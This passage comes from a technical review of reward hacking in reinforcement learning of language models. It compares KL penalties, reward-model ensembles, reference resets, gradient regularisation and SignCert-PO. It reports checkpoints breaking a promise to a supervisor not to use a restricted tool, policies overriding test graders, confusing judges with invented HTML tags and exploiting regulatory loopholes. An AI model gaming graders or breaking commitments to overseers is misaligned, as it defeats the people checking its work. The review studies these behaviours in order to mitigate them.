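In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but can't finish the task without it. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise, with each rate based on about 300 samples.

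| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often without any invented documents as it did when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint more honest, perhaps because both drew attention to honesty. The rates are therefore less informative than the gaps between them.

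The team also tested three harmless coding style habits, such as using list comprehensions or for-loops in Python, across 14 sets of tasks. On average, the gap in the grader's favour again grew over the run, though the amount varied by task. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, which is evidence against the idea that later checkpoints simply learn the documents better.

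This is good evidence that the tendency grew during one long run. It doesn't show whether a larger beta or a more accurate grader would have slowed the growth, because every checkpoint came from the same run. It also measures only the tendency, and how much the tendency lowers gold reward depends on the faults in the graders later used to score the model.

Training a model to hack had a similar effect in one case. Højmark and colleagues' shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports that a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to exploit its rewards had an average gap of 86 points on one coding habit, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. A version of Kimi K2.5 with similar training, which had not learned to hack as thoroughly, changed much less.

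*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes a training-course participant's attempt to repeat the o3 experiment on OLMo 3, whose developers had published checkpoints from before and after its training with automatic checkers. The growth in reward-seeking did not appear. OLMo 3 was trained on rule-based rewards without a KL penalty, so leaving out the penalty is evidently not enough to produce reward-seeking. The two models differ in too many other ways to isolate the cause of the different results.

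*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The variety of training tasks may be one such pressure. A toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, enough variety makes reward-seeking prevail even when it starts out very rare, and the boundary is close to a straight line on a log-log plot.

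A rough calculation shows why. As in the three-response example, assume that the first update to a behaviour is proportional to its probability times its advantage in reward. Suppose that 1% of responses in each environment use a trick that works only there, that 0.01% use general reasoning about the grader, and that both earn the same extra reward. With a single environment, the trick's first update is 100 times as large as the general strategy's. With 1,000 equally common environments, each trick gets only a thousandth of the training. If the same parameters control the general strategy everywhere, it gains from all of the training, and its first update is 10 times as large as any one trick's. The updates are equal at 100 environments, or at 1,000 if the general strategy is ten times rarer. Plotted on logarithmic axes, the break-even number of environments against the general strategy's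 rarity is a straight line.

The general strategy, like the exploit in the three-response example, can stay rare early in a run, when a test could easily miss it. This is a reason to audit checkpoints throughout training, as Højmark and colleagues advise.

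## Coding and rule-based tasks with known loopholes

A checker with a loophole gives some incorrect solutions the same reward as correct ones. Because researchers know what the loophole is, they can count how often a policy uses it, which is much harder with the scattered errors of a reward model. Studies from 2026 have conflicting results on the effect of the KL penalty in such tasks. The penalty made almost no difference in one study, eliminated hacking in another, and made hacking more common in a third.

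*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to earn points under simulated regulations. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used programming problems with a grader that the policy could override. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) used single-digit multiplication with a checker that also accepted certain wrong answers. The three papers measured hacking differently, so the percentages are comparable only within a row.

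| Study | Model | Beta | Hacking, no penalty | Hacking, penalty | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.001 to 0.5 | 70% of known loopholes found | 67–73% | Not measured | Not measured |
| Zhao and colleagues, ordinary penalty | Qwen3-4B | 0.05 | 49.8% of responses | 0.0% | 45.4% | 40.7% |
| Zhao and colleagues, penalty under a different prompt | Qwen3-4B | 0.05 | 49.8% of responses | 0.2% | 45.4% | 44.2% |
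| Li and colleagues | 101,706 parameters | 0.3 | About 2.5% of accepted answers | About 13% | 97.8% | 82.1% |

### Loopholes in simulated regulations

Liu and colleagues built 72 simulated settings, called SocioHack, each with written rules, a role for the policy and a scoring scheme. For 32 of them, the team took real regulations and removed the amendments that closed known loopholes. The policy writes a plan to score as many points as possible, and Gemini-3-flash identifies the actions in the plan and the points they earn. A plan uses a loophole if it complies with the written rules but defeats their purpose. After each successful exploit, the next prompt includes a new rule against it.

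Hacking is measured by recall, the share of the removed amendments that address a loophole the policy used in at least one plan. The team varied the KL coefficient, beta, in three settings: insider trading, international tax and bankruptcy. Average recall was 0.70 without a penalty, 0.67 with betas of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and 0.73 with betas of 0.05 and 0.5. Every individual recall is a multiple of 0.1, which is consistent with ten amendments per setting. If that is the number, each penalised average differs from the unpenalised one by one amendment out of 30. Matching errors alone could produce a difference of that size, because the model's matches between plans and amendments differed from those of human annotators on 7 of 100 pairs.

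This is weak evidence that penalties fail in general, because the starting model already found many of the loopholes. Across all 32 historical settings, reinforcement learning reached a recall of 61%. The frozen starting model reached 54% with the same number of samples, and 43% when its prompts also included the growing list of new rules. Even an infinitely strong penalty would leave the policy at about 43%, so on average a penalty could lower recall by at most about 18 percentage points.

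Recall also counts a loophole as found after a single use. Training in each setting produced only 60 plans, in ten rounds of six. If a penalty cut the use of a loophole from 90% of plans to 10%, the chance of seeing it at least once in 60 plans would still be 99.8%, so recall would hardly change. The policy also has little time to drift in ten rounds, so there is little drift for a penalty to limit.

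In five settings, the team extended training to 100 rounds without a penalty. Scores peaked by round 50 in all five, but the policy kept finding new loopholes and ended with 12 to 65 distinct ones per setting. Nobody has tested whether a penalty would slow this.

### A grader that the policy can override

Zhao and colleagues trained on medium and hard LeetCode problems. The training grader gave a response 3 points if it passed the real tests or supplied its own test function that ran without an error, plus 0.5 points if the code compiled. The team counted a response as hacking if it overrode the test and its solution was wrong. They checked for hacking on 150 held-out problems under four system prompts.

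The starting model never hacked under any of the four prompts. After 200 GRPO updates without a penalty, the policy hacked in 42% to 55% of responses, depending on the prompt. The rate was 53.6% even when the prompt explicitly prohibited hacking.

The team's own penalty differs from the ordinary one in the prompt under which it applies. During training, the system prompt describes the model as an expert Python programmer. An ordinary penalty compares the policy with the frozen starting model under that same prompt. Zhao and colleagues instead compare the two models under the default prompt, which has no system message, using responses that the policy samples there:

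penalty = weight × KL( π(· | default prompt) ‖ π₀(· | default prompt) )

They call this a reverse-KL penalty, but it has the same direction as the KL divergence in the standard objective and uses the usual reference model. The policy can still change under the training prompt as long as its default behaviour stays much the same.

With this penalty, hacking stayed at or below 0.7% under all four prompts at every weight tested, from 0.01 to 1. Larger weights mainly reduced accuracy. Zhao and colleagues suggest that discouraging the exploit under one prompt makes it rarer under the others, so training samples and reinforces it less often.

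The ordinary penalty also cut hacking to 0.0% under every prompt, so the choice of prompt does not explain why the penalty worked here and not in SocioHack, though it may explain the difference in accuracy. Averaged over the four prompts, accuracy was 39.5% before training, 44.0% after training without a penalty, 40.3% with the ordinary penalty and 44.2% with the default-prompt penalty. The ordinary penalty removed most of the improvement from training, much as developers of reasoning models had complained.

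The loss of accuracy is less certain than the effect on hacking. Each method had three random seeds, and under the training prompt the unpenalised runs had a standard deviation of 6.3 points. The 4.7-point gap between them and the runs with the ordinary penalty has a standard error of about 3.8 points. Zhao and colleagues report results for the ordinary penalty at only one beta, so a weaker penalty might have kept more of the gain.

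The suppression also might not last. An exploit earns 3 points more than a wrong solution that compiles. In the formula for q, with a beta of 0.05, that gap multiplies the exploit's odds by e^60, so even an extremely rare exploit would come to dominate on problems that the model can't solve. The formula is only a rough guide, because GRPO rescales rewards and applies its penalty token by token. Still, the penalty probably kept the policy from discovering the exploit within 200 updates but didn't remove the incentive to use it. Continuing the same runs for several thousand updates would test this.

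Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared coding runs with and without a KL penalty. The models learned to hack in both cases, but with the penalty their written reasoning matched their behaviour less often. The researchers call the result preliminary because it comes from three random seeds on one model and a single seed on another.

### The reference policy's mix of right and wrong answers

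In the multiplication experiment, training without the KL penalty reduced hacking, so adding the penalty resulted in more of it. Li and colleagues chose a task small enough that they could calculate every probability exactly. It has 64 problems and 100 possible two-digit answers. For each problem, the checker accepts the correct answer and one particular wrong answer. Supervised training included a small share of these wrong answers, and the resulting model was right 44% of the time. On average across problems, 12.8% of its accepted answers were wrong.

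Their proposition follows from the formula for q. For one problem, let G be the reference policy's probability of a correct answer and H its probability of a wrong answer that the checker accepts. Every accepted answer earns 1, so the optimal policy gives the two groups the probabilities

G × e^(1/beta) / Z and H × e^(1/beta) / Z

The wrong share of accepted answers is therefore

H / (G + H)

at every beta, because the exponential factor and Z cancel. Lowering beta increases the total probability of acceptance but leaves the mix of right and wrong answers as it was. The same cancellation applies to any update that multiplies each answer's probability by a factor depending only on its reward.

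If the share of accepted answers that are wrong stays at 12.8%, accuracy can't exceed 87.2% even when every answer passes. At a beta of 0.3, the exponential factor is only 28, so the policy still gives some answers that the checker rejects on hard problems. Applying the formula to the team's target starting probabilities gives an accuracy of about 82%, almost exactly the observed value. About two thirds of the fall from 97.8% comes from restoring the accepted wrong answers, and the rest comes from rejected answers that the penalty stops the policy from eliminating.

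Unpenalised training can depart from the starting mix because one network handles all the problems. Suppose the policy gives some wrong answer equally often on every problem, the checker accepts it on a fraction u of them, and the policy's overall pass rate is V. The update compares each reward with the average, so the answer's advantage is 1 − V where the checker accepts it and −V elsewhere. If these effects carry over equally between problems, the net push is

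u × (1 − V) − (1 − u) × V = u − V

When the pass rate is 0.5, training suppresses a wrong answer that passes on a quarter of the problems and reinforces one that passes on three quarters. The threshold for reinforcement rises with the pass rate, so training may reinforce a wrong answer early in a run and suppress it later.

This calculation covers only one of the ways problems influence each other. Li and colleagues found that the other influences were about as large, and that their more detailed version of the formula gave the right direction for 70% of individual problems. The learning rate also had a large effect. The table shows how unpenalised training changed the wrong share from its starting value of about 13%.

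| Problems that accept the same wrong answer | Learning rate | Wrong share of accepted answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 64 | 0.001 | 2.5% |
| 1 in 64 | 0.003 | About 3% |
| All | 0.001 | 16% |
| All | 0.003 | About 73% |

A strong penalty pulls the share back to about 13%, so it does harm when each wrong answer passes on only one problem. It should help greatly in the last row, where the checker's error can be exploited on every problem and training is fast, but this is a prediction because the team varied beta only at the lower learning rate.

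In coding, a missing test case usually lets through wrong solutions to one problem, while a way of overriding the grader works on every problem. The LeetCode loophole was of the second kind, so it is unsurprising that it became common in training without a KL penalty and that adding the penalty helped. The comparison with the multiplication model is loose, though, because that model is tiny and learned its wrong answers in supervised training, whereas the LeetCode policy found its exploit during reinforcement learning.

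A universal error can also be worth fixing first. In another test, Li and colleagues compared two repairs to the checker that removed the same number of accepted errors. Removing the one wrong answer that passed everywhere left accuracy 8 points higher than removing the scattered ones. At the faster learning rate, the difference was 38 points.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that no method using only the policy and the checker's verdicts can guarantee that accepted errors become rarer without correct answers becoming rarer too. This includes methods with a KL penalty. Suppose answers A and B both pass, and only A is correct. If only B were correct, the checker would return the same verdicts and training would proceed identically. An update that makes B rarer without making A rarer in the first case would therefore make the correct answer rarer in the second.

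The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds in every case, but a penalty can still work well when the starting model already favours correct answers. Zhao and colleagues started with such a model, which solved about 40% of the problems and showed no hacking. To do better reliably, a developer needs independent information about which accepted answers are correct.

### How likely the exploit is at the start

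What the penalty can achieve depends mostly on how common the exploit already is under the reference policy, compared with correct answers. Consider a problem on which only one response passes, which may be a correct solution or an exploit. If the reference policy gives it with probability p, and passing earns 1 point, the optimal policy gives it with probability

p × e^(1/beta) / (1 − p + p × e^(1/beta))

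| Beta | Starts at 20% | Starts at 1 in 1,000 | Starts at 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.5% | 0.27% | 0.0003% |
| 0.5 | 64.9% | 0.73% | 0.0007% |
| 0.2 | 97.4% | 12.9% | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 100.0% | 95.7% | 2.2% |
| 0.07 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 61.5% |
| 0.05 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% |

If the model initially uses the exploit once in a million attempts, a beta of 0.1 works well. It keeps the exploit at about 2% of attempts, and the model almost always solves a problem that it initially solved once in a thousand attempts. If the exploit starts at 20%, its probability doubles even at a beta of 1, and the model still almost never solves that problem. Any penalty strong enough to restrain a common exploit also prevents the model from learning solutions that are equally common or rarer.

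When a correct solution and an exploit both pass on the same problem, the ratio of their probabilities stays fixed. An exploit that starts with a probability of one in a million therefore remains negligible at every beta if the model already solves the problem 20% of the time. The exploit is a danger mainly on problems the model can't yet solve, where it may be the only response that earns a reward.

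How likely each model was to exploit loopholes before training explains much of the difference between the experiments' results. In SocioHack, the frozen model already found around half of the known loopholes. In the multiplication task, about an eighth of accepted answers were wrong before reinforcement learning began. In the LeetCode experiment, the exploit was too rare to appear in the test of the starting model, and an ordinary penalty kept it rare for the whole run.

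However, a developer can't easily verify that an exploit is rare enough, because a small test can miss an exploit that will turn up in training, as with the language-model judges. Finding no hacks in 150 responses is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%, and each LeetCode run sampled 51,200 responses. EleutherAI, a research group, has tried to estimate much smaller probabilities by importance sampling, which draws responses from a distribution where hacks are more common and corrects for the difference. If the estimated rate implies far less than one hack over a whole run, the run is unlikely to produce a policy that hacks. But many different texts can carry out the same exploit, and an estimate that misses most of them will be too low.

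The starting rate of hacking is also a poor predictor of when hacking will take over. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs of models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on LeetCode problems with two kinds of loophole. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the responses exploited a loophole. Some policies with a higher starting rate reached onset later than policies with a lower one. For the same starting policy, onset also depended on the learning rate, and it came earlier when more responses were sampled per problem or when the problems were arranged from easy to hard.

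## Alternatives tested against a larger penalty coefficient

If every beta gives the same gold-KL frontier, as Gao and colleagues found, raising beta can only end training at an earlier point on that curve. To reach a higher gold reward at the same KL divergence, training has to reinforce different responses. The chi-squared penalty is meant to achieve this by penalizing increases in the probability of rare responses far more heavily than the KL penalty does. Other methods try to detect unreliable individual scores, or steer training away from regions where scores tend to be wrong.

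In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) derived the highest reward that any method can reach at a given KL divergence, and estimated it from samples of the starting model. On a safety task and a summarisation task, best-of-n came close to this limit, while PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short. But the limit applies to whichever reward the training uses. Gao and colleagues' penalised runs had a higher proxy reward than unpenalised runs at the same KL divergence but no higher gold reward, so a more efficient optimiser helps only if the reward model's scores are accurate.

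### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five copies of one pretrained model on the same comparisons. Only the random seed differed, which changed the initial output layer and the order of the data. They compared three ways of combining the scores:

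mean: average score

worst-case: lowest score

uncertainty-weighted: average score − lambda × variance of the scores

Suppose that in the three-response example, all five reward models score the dull and good answers correctly. Four of them score the exploit at 3, and the fifth scores it at its true value of −2. The variance of the exploit's five scores is 4.

| Rule | Exploit's score | Beta below which gold reward is negative |
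|---|---|---|
| One of the four faulty models alone | 3 | 0.32 |
| Mean | 2 | 0.16 |
| Uncertainty-weighted, lambda 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.10 |
| Uncertainty-weighted, lambda 0.5 | 0 | None |
| Worst-case | −2 | None |

Averaging the ensemble's scores only reduces an overestimate, while the worst-case rule, which takes the lowest score, removes it as long as one member is right. However, the worst-case rule also gives an excellent answer a low score if a single member underrates it.

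Coste and colleagues used the design of the 2022 scaling-law study, with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. In some experiments, they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between raters. With best-of-n, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules produced no overoptimization up to n = 12,500, or about 8.4 nats, but the mean rule did when the labels were noisy.

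Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious ensemble rules reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a coefficient (beta) of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed a coefficient 20 times as large, 0.2, to prevent overoptimization, and its final gold reward was considerably lower than the ensemble's.

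Disagreement between the ensemble members helps explain the result. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores rose about 2.5-fold during training under the mean rule, but only about 20% under the uncertainty-weighted rule. The mean rule let the policy move towards responses that some members overrated. The gains persisted when each member had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the policy, so an ensemble can add to the benefit of a larger reward model. All these PPO runs had a fixed length, mostly 3,000 steps, so a decline might have appeared later.

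### Errors that every member shares

If all five reward models gave the exploit a score of 3, its average and lowest scores would both be 3 and the variance would be zero. None of the three rules would help, and the models' complete agreement would look reassuring.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied how common such shared errors are. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each five times. This gave 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks: summarisation, helpful dialogue and factual consistency.

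The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. The summarisation models with 770 million parameters averaged 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. Yet two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 summaries was best. Their disagreement grew as a policy was trained against one of them, particularly when the KL penalty was weak. The preference data had largely not determined how they would score unfamiliar responses.

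Reward models that shared a pretraining run made more similar errors. Ensembles with different pretraining seeds therefore worked better than ensembles that varied only the fine-tuning seed, like those of Coste and colleagues, and both kinds beat a single reward model. Anthropic's 2022 test used two reward models trained on separate halves of the data, but both started from the same pretrained model, so Eisenstein and colleagues think the test may have understated reward hacking.

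Varying the pretraining of ensemble members did not remove every exploit. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats. All members of the ensemble rewarded these patterns, as expected when members learn from the same comparisons. If preferred answers in the data tend to be longer, every member can learn to reward length, whatever its seed.

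Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a matching result. If the members' errors are unbiased, training on a growing ensemble approaches the outcome of training on the gold reward. If the errors have a part in common, that part remains. Even partial overlap limits the benefit. When each member's error has variance v and any two errors have correlation c, the average of n members has error variance

v × (c + (1 − c)/n)

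With a correlation of 0.5, five members reduce the variance by 40%, and no number of members can reduce it by more than half.

The worst-case rule can also fail because the Bradley-Terry loss lets each reward model add its own constant to all its scores for a prompt. The lowest score may then come from whichever ensemble member has the lowest constant. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small loss term that pulled the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

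They trained policies roughly to convergence at several values of beta and found that ensembles gave a higher reward at a given KL divergence. This is evidence that better scores improve the tradeoff between reward and KL divergence, while the penalty controls where a policy falls on that tradeoff. They measured quality with a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, which may have shared some of the errors, so they also had PaLM 2, a general language model, compare the responses.

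### How much pessimism

The three rules look unrelated, but Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all of them from one formula. They treat the reward for a response as uncertain, with a distribution p, such as the five scores from an ensemble. An imaginary adversary may replace p with a less favourable distribution, at a cost of tau times the KL divergence between the two. The response's reward after the adversary's best move is

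−tau × log E_p[e^(−r/tau)]

A very large tau makes changes too expensive for the adversary, and the formula gives the mean. As tau approaches zero, it gives the lowest score. If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance v, it gives exactly

μ − v/(2 × tau)

which is the uncertainty-weighted rule with lambda equal to 1/(2 × tau). For other distributions this is an approximation, and it can be poor. For the five scores above, the exact value at a tau of 0.2 is −1.68, but the approximation gives −8, far below any member's score.

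Hahami and colleagues suggest setting tau equal to beta, which removes the need to tune lambda. Putting the result into the formula for q multiplies each response's reference probability by

exp( μ/beta − v/(2 × beta²) )

As beta falls, the deduction for uncertainty grows faster than the reward. For example, suppose the exploit has a mean score of 2 and a variance of 4, and the good answer has a certain score of 1. With the deduction, the odds of the exploit relative to the good answer are never more than about 13% higher than under the reference policy, and they are lower at any beta below 2. Training on the mean score alone would multiply those odds by about 22,000 at a beta of 0.1. Pessimism can therefore raise the frontier because it discourages only uncertain responses, whereas a larger beta discourages movement towards every response.

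The suggested setting is probably too cautious for real ensembles. At a beta of 0.01, it gives a lambda of 50, while Coste and colleagues used 0.1 when they tracked the members' disagreement under PPO. Hahami and colleagues ran no experiments, but they note that tau and beta serve different purposes and need not be equal, and that a tuned lambda may compensate for variances that don't reflect the true uncertainty. A variance estimated from five members also has a typical error of about 71%, and it doesn't capture errors that all members share.

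### Flat optima and accurate scores

Ackermann and colleagues use a single reward model and look for unreliable scores by examining the shape of the reward. They argue that exploits often sit on sharp peaks, where a small change to the policy's parameters lowers the proxy reward much more than it would on a flat peak. For example, a judge may pass a wrong answer only when its brackets are arranged in a particular way.

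They argue that penalising the size of the gradient steers training towards flat maxima, where similar responses from the policy mostly receive similar scores. They also argue that if the true reward changes only slowly between similar responses, a large jump in score between two of them must be an error.

The last step can be made precise. Call two responses close if their true rewards differ by at most g, and suppose that a share P of the pairs that the policy produces are close but differ in proxy reward by more than K, where K is larger than g. The reward model's Bradley-Terry loss on the policy's responses then exceeds the best possible loss by at least

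2 × (σ(K) − σ(g))² × P

With g at 0.5, K at 3 and P at 10%, the excess is at least 0.022. Sharp peaks thus imply inaccurate scores, but a reward model can also be inaccurate without them.

The assumptions fit language models only loosely. The proof covers continuous actions drawn from a normal distribution, not text, and requires a measure of distance under which the true reward is smooth. Measuring distance by wording would not meet this requirement, because adding the word "not" barely changes a sentence but can make a correct answer wrong. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance by meaning, but concede that in mathematics the true reward might be positive only for one exact answer.

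They also warn that their method could cause reward hacking by favouring maxima that are flat but wrong, where the small gradient would give false reassurance. They did not observe this and know of no proxy that behaves this way. A steady preference for longer answers seems a plausible candidate, since adding a sentence would change the score only a little. An ensemble can also miss this kind of error.

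### Resetting the reference policy

A reference reset replaces the reference policy with the current policy during training, as DeepSeek did every 400 steps. In theory, resets should change nothing except the strength of the penalty. If each stage reaches its exact solution, the policy after k stages is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(k × r(y)/beta)

which is also the solution for a single stage with a penalty of beta/k. Five stages at 0.3 should therefore end at the same policy as one stage at 0.06.

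Ackermann and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. With the 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy, the two settings reached roughly similar proxy rewards by step 1,200, as the theory predicts. But the gold reward was significantly higher with resets. The table shows how often the gold model preferred each policy's summaries to the reference summaries.

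| Policy | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO with a fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For Pythia 1B, none of six betas between 0.03 and 0.08 with a fixed reference matched resets when gold reward was plotted against KL divergence from the original policy. Another alternative kept the original reference and divided beta by the number of the current stage. This schedule has the same theoretical end point as resets at every stage. It beat a constant beta but fell short of resets.

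This is the clearest case of a higher frontier in these experiments. The formula for q can't explain it, because the methods share an end point and differ only in how they approach it. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gain to flatter maxima. At the start of each stage, the gradient grew while proxy reward climbed quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank, along with the sharpness of the maximum and the reward model's error on the policy's responses. The next stage then started where the scores were more accurate. Longer stages also improved the trade-off between gold reward and KL divergence, which is consistent with this explanation.

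These observations don't prove that flatness caused the gain. A stronger penalty within each stage also keeps the policy near the region it has just reached, and Ackermann and colleagues use this to explain why the falling schedule did worse. Resets also require many more gradient steps, and they made little difference to DPO, perhaps because DPO has no separate reward model with sharp peaks to avoid.

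### Penalising the gradient directly

Gradient regularisation aims for flat maxima without waiting for a stage to converge. The objective becomes

E[r(x, y)] − gamma × ‖gradient of E[r(x, y)]‖²

where gamma sets the strength. To estimate the effect of the second term, the algorithm calculates the gradient, moves the parameters a tiny distance along it, and calculates it again. A large difference between the two gradients means that the reward curves sharply in that direction. The same sampled responses serve for both calculations, so the cost is small. In one set of mathematics runs, the extra work lengthened the update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while writing the responses took 7.4 seconds.

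Ackermann and colleagues compared gradient regularisation with the KL penalty on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preference labels and judged the results. With a 3-billion-parameter policy, the win rate against reference answers was 44.2% without regularisation, 52.8% with a KL penalty, 49.2% with resets and 59.2% with gradient regularisation.

Every method in that comparison used early stopping, so the KL penalty had an effect beyond that of early stopping. This conflicts with the 2022 finding that the two are equivalent. The results may differ because Ackermann and colleagues made only one update per batch, which gives PPO-style clipping no effect, whereas clipping still restrained Gao and colleagues' unpenalised runs.

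To test whether the quality of the reward model mattered, the researchers repeated the whole pipeline for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy three times, with new supervised training and a new reward model each time.

| Pipeline | KL penalty | Resets | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25.1% | 22.3% | 28.3% |
| Second | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| Third | 38.5% | 42.4% | 40.2% |

They conclude that gradient regularisation is more robust to weak reward models, while resets did slightly better with the most accurate reward model. The comparison with resets supports this, but gradient regularisation led the KL penalty by only 1.6 to 3.2 points across the three pipelines. Results varied much more between pipelines, by over 13 points for the KL penalty alone.

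Results were more pronounced with a language-model judge. Policies answered grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, and a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that could see the true answer scored each response from 1 to 5. For comparison, other runs used a program to check the answers. Both versions also rewarded correct formatting. The table shows accuracy on test problems at the end of training.

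| Policy | Source of reward | No regularisation | KL penalty, beta 0.05 | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Judge | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| 1.5B | Judge | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| 0.5B | Checker | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| 1.5B | Checker | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

The KL penalty clearly helped when the reward came from the judge. Without it, the policy learned to confuse the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, and the larger policy's accuracy ended far below its initial 37.5%. The same beta was harmful with the more reliable checker, where it lowered the smaller policy's accuracy by about 8 points.

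The 1.9% figure overstates the benefit of both methods for a developer who monitors true accuracy, because accuracy in the smaller policy's unregularised run peaked early and then fell, so early stopping would have preserved some of the gain. If the developer can't measure true accuracy, the final result is the right one to compare against.

Gradient regularisation also partly made up for a weaker judge. The smaller policy reached about the same accuracy with regularisation and the 1.5-billion-parameter judge as without regularisation and with a 4-billion-parameter judge. Training took 84 minutes in the first case and 88 in the second.

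Gradient regularisation did less well on the summarisation task. In an ablation with Pythia 1B, its best run won 58.4% of comparisons, below the 62.2% for a tuned KL penalty and well below the 78.1% for resets. This result comes from a single seed, and the runs may have differed in length, but it is a reason not to treat gradient regularisation and resets as interchangeable ways of reaching flat maxima.

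### Updates the reward model cannot support

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) introduce SignCert-PO in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The method measures how much the reward model would have to change to flip the sign of each response's advantage. The advantage here is the response's score minus the group's average, and its sign determines whether training reinforces or suppresses the response.

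Most reward models compute a long list of features from the response and then take a weighted sum. Let h be the features of a response, h̄ their average over the group, and A the advantage. If the weights change by a vector d, the advantage changes by the product d · (h − h̄). The smallest change that flips the sign therefore has length

radius = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

A response has a small radius if its score is close to the average or its features are far from those of the other responses. SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by

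1 − ε/radius

which amounts to moving it towards zero, and possibly past it, by ε × ‖h − h̄‖. Suppose two responses each have an advantage of 0.5, their feature distances are 1 and 5, and ε is 0.2. Their new advantages are 0.3 and −0.5. Training still reinforces the first but now suppresses the second, whose high score a small change in the reward model could have erased.

The same rule can reinforce an unusual response that scored below average, so it isn't simply pessimistic. The method chooses ε for each batch so that a fixed share of responses change sign. In the best setting for Pythia 1B, the policy moved against the reward model's score on 40% of responses.

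Changing only the final weights is a simplification, since the features could also be wrong. Ono and colleagues tested this simplification by adding random noise to all of the reward model's parameters. The rank correlation between a response's radius and how often the response kept its sign was 0.72. Responses with a larger radius were also more likely to have the same sign under the gold reward model.

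They tested the method on the same summarisation task, with the same gold reward model for the smaller policies. At the end of training, Pythia 1B trained with the method won 60.0% of comparisons with the human-written summaries, against 21.0% with ordinary GRPO and 6.1% with an uncertainty-weighted ensemble. It also reached a higher gold reward at a lower KL divergence than with ordinary training. The reward model's accuracy on the policy's responses stayed around 60%, while under ordinary GRPO it fell towards 50%, the level expected by chance.

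SignCert-PO still needed a KL penalty. At a beta of 0.001, gold reward collapsed with or without SignCert-PO. At 0.005 and 0.01, SignCert-PO did better than ordinary GRPO at the same beta. Larger betas kept ordinary GRPO at a lower KL divergence, but none of the larger betas tested raised its gold reward to SignCert-PO's peak.

SignCert-PO's benefit over ordinary GRPO depended on the model. With Qwen 2.5 1.5B, SignCert-PO won 66.0% of comparisons and GRPO won 66.9%. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the figures were 91.2% and 89.9%. The largest gains came with weak reward models trained on little data.

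Most of the gain for Pythia 1B also came from weighting responses by the size of the advantage, which is simpler than using the method's geometry. When Ono and colleagues used this weighting alone, ignoring feature distance, the win rate was 54.3%, accounting for 33 of the 39 points by which the full method beat ordinary GRPO. Near-ties were evidently the main source of unreliable updates.

### How well the baselines were tuned

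The 60.0% and 21.0% figures are for policies at the end of training. At their best checkpoints, SignCert-PO reached 62.1% and ordinary GRPO reached 55.8%, so early stopping would have reduced SignCert-PO's lead from 39 points to about 6. Picking the best checkpoint required the gold reward model, but Ono and colleagues also used that model to choose every method's settings, on the same prompts they used for evaluation.

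The ensemble's 6.1% is weak evidence against ensembles in general. The policy scored 15.7% before reinforcement learning, and Coste and colleagues' ensembles consistently matched or beat a single reward model. Ono and colleagues tested whether the ensemble's members were too small, but members as large as the policy scored 5.9%. However, they used three members, and Coste and colleagues had found a noticeable improvement from three to four. They also describe no search over the weight on uncertainty, though they searched six values of SignCert-PO's main setting. Errors shared by the members could explain why the ensemble didn't improve on one reward model, but they less easily explain a result this much worse.

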